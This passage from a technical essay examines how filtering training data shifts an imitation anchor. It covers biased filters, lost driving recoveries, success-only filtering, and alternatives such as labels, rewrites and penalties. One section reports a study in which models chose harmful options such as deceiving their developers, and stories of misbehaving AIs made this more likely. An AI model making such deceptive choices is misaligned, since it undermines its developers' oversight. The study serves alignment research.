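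In the study by Lee and colleagues, three security experts spent three weeks reviewing and repairing 17,907 snippets that the scanners had flagged. If they divided the snippets among themselves and worked normal hours, they had little more than a minute for each. At that speed, the same team could check 3,000 snippets in less than three days, but 3 million would take about ten years.

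## Does filtering bias the anchor, and what can replace it?

Filtering that removes only a few percent of the data barely changes an anchor overall, but it can badly distort particular topics and situations. Filters remove text about some groups more often than text about others, and they can delete examples of how people get out of danger. Several of the more successful alternatives keep the dangerous situation in the data and add a better response to it.

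### How much everything else shifts

If a filter removes a fraction ρ of what people do in some situation, each remaining action becomes 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The KL divergence of the filtered anchor from the original is −ln(1 − ρ). Removing 5% gives a factor of 1.05 and a divergence of 0.05 nats, which is trivial. Even the strong filter for dangerous biology, which removed 8.4% of the main training data, made the other documents only 1.09 times as common.

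A filter works like a quantilizer that keeps a fraction 1 − ρ of the data and uses the detector's output as its proxy. Applying a second quantilizer, with parameter q, to the filtered data can make an action up to 1/(q(1 − ρ)) times as likely as it was among the original demonstrators. A policy within D nats of the filtered anchor can be up to D − ln(1 − ρ) nats from the original anchor.

A filter that removes 5% of a whole dataset may remove 80% of the examples of one kind, and for that kind the factor is 5 and the divergence is 1.6 nats. Suppose, using invented figures, that a word list deletes 80% of the pages that answer questions about contraception because they contain sexual terms. Another 2% of the pages give dangerous advice in words that aren't on the list, and after filtering they make up 10% of those that remain. The cap for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 then rises from 20% to 100%,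 so it no longer protects against that advice.

This calculation assumes a perfect imitator. If filtering removes most of the examples on a topic, a real model may rely on what it learned from related topics, which could make the results better or worse.

### Who and what gets removed

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested how filters affect different groups of people. They drew five samples from Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up in the public database Wikidata. They then applied seven filters and counted the mentions that each removed. "Post-colonial" is their term for a group that includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. These are the results for six of the filters:

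| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs (HateBase) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
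| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and the FastText classifier removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men of the same origin, but the effect on the whole dataset is small. The C4 word list lowers women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The losses are concentrated in certain topics. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common in the data. Among post-colonial women, the occupation of model was similarly overrepresented in what the filters removed.

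The choice of detector largely determines which topics a filter removes most. The C4 list most often matched sexual words, while the slur list's most frequent matches included "slave" and even "married to". The classifiers FastText and profanity-check flagged similar numbers of sentences, but profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText did.

The last two filters in the table select for quality by keeping documents that resemble a trusted source. They are a poor substitute for a harm filter. The one based on OpenWebText removed 45% of the sentences but only 31% of those the harm filters had flagged, so the flagged share of the remaining text rose by about a quarter.

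A larger audit from June 2026 found wider gaps. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined 72,659 Common Crawl sentences that at least one of four training-data filters had flagged. They also ran three guardrails on them, which are models that screen prompts and answers when an assistant is in use. This table shows how often the C4 word list and the guardrails flagged sentences that mention each group:

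| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word list used for C4 | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The filters flagged mentions of Central Americans most often. The word list flagged 99.3% of them. Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% of the sentences about other regions and 6.5% of those about Western Europe.

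Every sentence in the set had already triggered at least one filter, so these percentages don't give the share of all mentions that a filter would remove. They also don't show that the systems react to the group itself. Some of the sentences are escort advertisements, and a few sites repeating the same advertisement could produce an extreme figure for a region with few mentions.

Two students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones that filters had flagged. One such sentence explains how doctors examine warts. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the filters disagreed on them, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary web text could be quite different. Still, the filters' flags don't seem to closely match what people consider harmful.

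Both studies examine who is mentioned in a text, not who wrote it, so they can't measure the effect of filtering on dialects. The evidence on dialects is older and mostly concerns the detectors. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues linked higher toxicity scores to African American English. Stranisci and colleagues also cite 2024 work that found detectors of harmful speech do worst on text by the communities they are supposed to protect, partly because members use reclaimed slurs among themselves. An assistant anchored to text filtered with such detectors would have fewer examples of how these people write and of good replies to them.

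### Losing the recoveries

A filter that deletes every driving scene with a close call also deletes the braking and swerving that prevented a crash, so a planner trained on the remaining scenes has no examples of how to respond when a crash is imminent.

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) shows how demonstrations that are too uniform can make a planner fail. The researchers trained a planner on simulated driving by a rule-based program that changed lanes in nearly the same way every time. At moderate distances, the planner steered around an obstacle. When the researchers moved the car closer to the obstacle, the planner did not steer more sharply, and its planned path ran into the obstacle.

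Planners trained on ordinary driving logs have similar trouble with rare dangers. *OnCue* (2026) tests them with road users who emerge from behind something that blocks the view. A planner fine-tuned only on such logs hit the road user in 78.4% of the tests and responded safely in 6.5%.

Adding dangerous scenes can help a lot, but the response recorded in them seems to matter. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares several kinds of additional training data for two planners. These are their collision rates in simulated near-crash situations:

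| Added training data | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recoveries | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Dangerous scenes in which the car keeps to its recorded route | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Dangerous scenes generated for the particular planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

In the third row, another vehicle creates a danger but the demonstration doesn't react to it. That data helped one planner but not the other. The scenes in the last row target each planner's weaknesses and also include reactions, such as swerving around a nearly stopped vehicle, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of better targeting from that of better responses.

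The gains also depend on the planner. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), training on generated dangerous scenes cut SparseDrive's collision rate from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD's only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

These experiments measure the benefit of adding dangerous scenes. To measure how much filtering hurts the planner, researchers would have to remove the close calls from a large set of human recordings, retrain the planner and test it in near-crash situations. Filtering may hurt it only slightly if the original recordings contained few recoveries.

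In code, the equivalent of a recovery is a commit that fixes a flaw. A filter that deletes every vulnerable file also deletes the code as it was before each fix, which a coding agent might need to recognise the same flaw in its own work.

### Removing only what ended badly

Developers can also filter by outcome, for example by deleting every trip that ended in a crash. This leaves nearly all the reckless driving in the data, because reckless drivers usually don't crash.

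Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of overtaking manoeuvres are reckless. A crash results from 1% of the reckless manoeuvres and 0.01% of the careful ones. After the developers delete all the crashes, 9.91% of the remaining manoeuvres are still reckless. A perfect imitator of the filtered data would crash in 0.108% of manoeuvres, while the original drivers crashed in 0.109%. An auditor who saw only the filtered data would report a crash rate of zero.

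Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a general version of this. For a single decision, the relative improvement in success rate from imitating only the successes equals the variance of that rate across the demonstrators' actions, divided by the square of its mean. If one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and people choose each equally often, imitating their successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better option would raise it to 50.5%.

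Imitating successful runs exactly can't lower the success rate, so this kind of filtering is safe but may achieve very little. Russo also points out that successful runs contain lucky events as well as good actions, and that an imitator can copy only the actions.

Selecting the very best outcomes is riskier. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang et al., 2022) simulated a car following another on a straight road. Half the time, the car in front braked hard at the last moment, which the follower could not predict. The training data came from driving programs with different levels of aggressiveness, some of which crashed. The score rewarded distance and heavily penalised crashes.

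In a driving experiment, a model that imitated all the data never crashed. Another model learned to choose actions that matched a requested score. When the researchers requested the highest score in the data, it crashed every time the car in front braked, which happened in half of all trials. The highest scores in the data came from aggressive driving when the car in front happened not to brake. This is consistent with Russo's result, which covers filtering on the success that designers care about. He warns that selecting runs above some score can favour a different goal.

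The effect was much less clear in more realistic simulations. On one set of town routes, the model that aimed for the highest score succeeded 92% of the time and the plain imitator 95%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. On another set, the score-seeking model had 1.7 collisions per kilometre against the imitator's 4.6, though its results varied widely. Selecting for luck is probably most dangerous where the outcome depends heavily on something the demonstrator couldn't foresee.

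Medicine has the same problem. If developers keep only the records of patients who survived, they also keep bad doses given to patients strong enough to tolerate them. To filter these out, developers have to judge each decision by what the doctor or driver knew at the time, which requires a much better detector than a list of deaths or crashes.

### Do models need bad examples?

Language models seem to benefit from some harmful text, mainly because it helps them recognise harm. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered for toxicity with Perspective API. Stricter filtering made the models produce less toxic text but made them worse at identifying it, even after further training on that task. Removing the most toxic 24% of documents lowered their average score on question answering by 2%,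 and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%.

Part of that loss could come from having less data. But when Longpre and colleagues instead removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, question answering improved by 1.7%, and the resulting models were the best at identifying toxicity. The least toxic documents may have been dull, such as lists and product descriptions, so this result doesn't prove that toxic text is useful for answering questions.

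A later experiment tested whether toxic text makes a model easier to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion parameters on C4, to which they added varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. These are average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts:

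| Later treatment | Trained on C4 only | Trained with 10% 4chan text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of the model's internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained with 4chan text started out more toxic but was less toxic after every treatment, and the pattern held on a second set of prompts. Li and colleagues found that the model's internal representation of toxicity was easier to separate from other concepts, which would make it easier to suppress. Adding more 4chan text did not keep increasing the benefit. With DPO, the toxicity score was about the same at 15% 4chan text and rose again at 20%.

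For an anchored system, adding toxic text raises the harm rate and weakens the guarantee if the anchor is the untreated model, but may improve the guarantee if the anchor is the treated model. DPO is particularly relevant because its training objective is derived from a KL penalty towards the starting model, and here a more toxic starting model led to a less toxic result.

The evidence on text about AI is more mixed. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. They then asked what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios with one acceptable option and one harmful but tempting one, such as deceiving its developers. The added documents covered similar scenarios to some of the questions, and the researchers held back the other questions as a check. The models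 chose the harmful option this often:

| Training text | Questions with related documents | Held-back questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly helped here, unlike in Maini and colleagues' experiment on harmful requests. But it helped much less than adding good examples, which made up only about 1% of the training text. Combining the two worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

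All the models then received the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the harmful option 34% of the time, while the model given good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on additional stories of bad behaviour did better than the unfiltered one, as the 4chan experiment would suggest. However, Tice and colleagues found that such stories could make the finished assistant worse if they came only towards the end of the earlier training, so later training cannot be relied on to turn bad examples into an advantage.

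The study trained one model per condition, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. Many of its good examples also resemble recoveries in driving, because they describe an AI that considers the harmful action and then decides against it. A filtered dataset contains neither step.

### What the alternatives do to the cap

Suppose a detector flags a fraction ρ of what people do in response to some request, and misses harmful actions that make up a fraction m. For a perfect imitator, the alternatives to removal lead to these caps on a quantilizer's harm rate:

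| What developers do | Cap on harm |
| --- | --- |
| Remove flagged examples | m / (q(1 − ρ)) |
| Label them and ask for unflagged behaviour | m / (q(1 − ρ)) |
| Replace them with corrected versions | (m + harm left in the corrections) / q |
| Have a model rewrite them freely | Depends on the rewriting model |
| Collect data from better demonstrators | The new demonstrators' harm rate / q |
| Rank flagged actions last | m / q |

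The last row assumes that unflagged actions make up at least a fraction q of the anchor, so the quantilizer never has to choose a flagged one.

### Labels

Developers can leave harmful text in the data, mark it as harmful, and later ask the model for harmless text. Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed adding either a toxicity score to each training example or a sentence stating whether the example is toxic. When Li and colleagues tested both methods, toxicity fell from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, respectively, on one set of prompts, but only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1 on the other.

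Maini and colleagues instead scattered a warning marker across 5% of the positions in unsafe passages. While the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. Harmful requests had succeeded 20% of the time with the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons described earlier. Adding the markers and the search cut this to about 8%. Introducing the markers only during later fine-tuning resulted in a rate of about 30%, so the model apparently has to learn the distinction between safe and unsafe text early.

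Labelling harmful pages gives no better guarantee than removing them with the same detector. The harmful pages that the detector misses get no label, so a perfect imitator asked for unlabelled text produces them exactly as often as if the developers had deleted the labelled pages. The advantage of labelling is that the model still learns about the subject and can recognise harm.

The disadvantage is that the model can still produce the harmful behaviour. In the earlier Common Crawl example with a false-positive rate of 1%, just over three quarters of the flagged pages were toxic, so anyone who could make a perfect imitator write flagged text would get toxic pages at the same rate. A guarantee for labelled data therefore depends on users being unable to change the label. Developers using a KL penalty also have to measure the divergence from the model conditioned on the good label, because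 without that label the anchor includes all the harm.

### Corrections and rewrites

Jahanshahi and Mockus proposed replacing a vulnerable file with its fixed version, which keeps the situation and changes only the response. This avoids making other flaws more common, as removal can. In the invented contraception example, removing the flagged pages would raise the share of dangerous advice from 2% to 10%, but correcting them would keep it at 2% if the corrections contained no dangerous advice.

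Most vulnerable code probably has no known correction, since most files in The Stack v2 had no newer version. The method would therefore miss most of it, leaving m close to the original harm rate. A fixed file can also contain other, undiscovered vulnerabilities.

A language model can replace almost any text, including text that has no natural correction. In one example from Maini and colleagues, a web page shows a postcard of a lynching with hardly any comment. The rewritten version keeps the facts but presents them as a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child, a form that few people would object to a model imitating.

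But the parent and child never existed. The anchor now partly imitates the model that generated them, so a harm rate measured in human data no longer gives a cap. Developers would have to measure harm in the rewritten data, preferably with a detector unrelated to the rewriting model, since that model may repeat harmful claims it fails to detect.

### Better demonstrators

Another option is to collect safer demonstrations. *DiscoDemo* (2026) tested this with robot demonstrations that a reinforcement-learning system generated in simulation. Only 31% of successful attempts on one task and 24% on another met the safety criteria, such as avoiding forbidden contact. Penalising unsafe contact while training the demonstrator raised these shares to 50% and 46%, so a developer with safer demonstrators can discard fewer examples. Filtering reduced unsafe contact more than the penalty did, and combining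 the two reduced it most.

Choosing good human demonstrators is harder because crash records contain little information about how safely people drive. At the national rate of police-reported crashes, about 97.5% of people driving 12,000 miles in a year would have no crash. If a group of drivers crashed ten times as often, 78% would still have a clean record for the year. Developers would learn more from drivers' following distance and speed, because those habits show up on every trip.

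Careful demonstrators may also never get into the situations a system needs to recover from. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) proposes deliberately pushing the demonstrator towards dangerous states, so that the data includes recoveries without the carelessness that usually precedes them. This is easy in a simulator but much harder to justify on a public road.

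Better demonstrators are the only option in the table that can also reduce harms no detector recognises. A programmer who understands security will avoid many flaws that aren't in any scanner's rules. But the lower harm rate applies only to the kinds of situations these people demonstrated. In other situations, the system would have to extrapolate or, like the cautious imitator described earlier, ask a person for help.

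### A cost for known harms

Developers can also leave the data alone and subtract reward for harms they know how to detect. For a quantilizer, a large enough penalty moves every flagged action to the bottom of the ranking. Removing those actions from the anchor and choosing from the top fraction q gives the same result as penalising them and choosing from the top fraction q(1 − ρ). The smaller fraction shows how much selection the filter adds. If a filter would remove 80% of the examples, using a penalty instead with the same q makes the cap five times lower.

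The detector then has to check every candidate while the system is in use, instead of checking the training data once. This takes more computation, but the detector can use information that training data often lacks, such as where a program's input comes from. Developers can also add a newly discovered harm to the penalty without retraining the anchor.

A penalty can work even if people in the data rarely make the mistake it targets. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) compares a driving policy trained only to imitate people with one that is also rewarded for avoiding collisions. The researchers suspect that the imitation-only policy had more small collisions because a slight bump barely changes how human its driving looks. The combined policy avoided some of these. It learned traffic rules only by imitation, and a few of its remaining failures came from breaking them.
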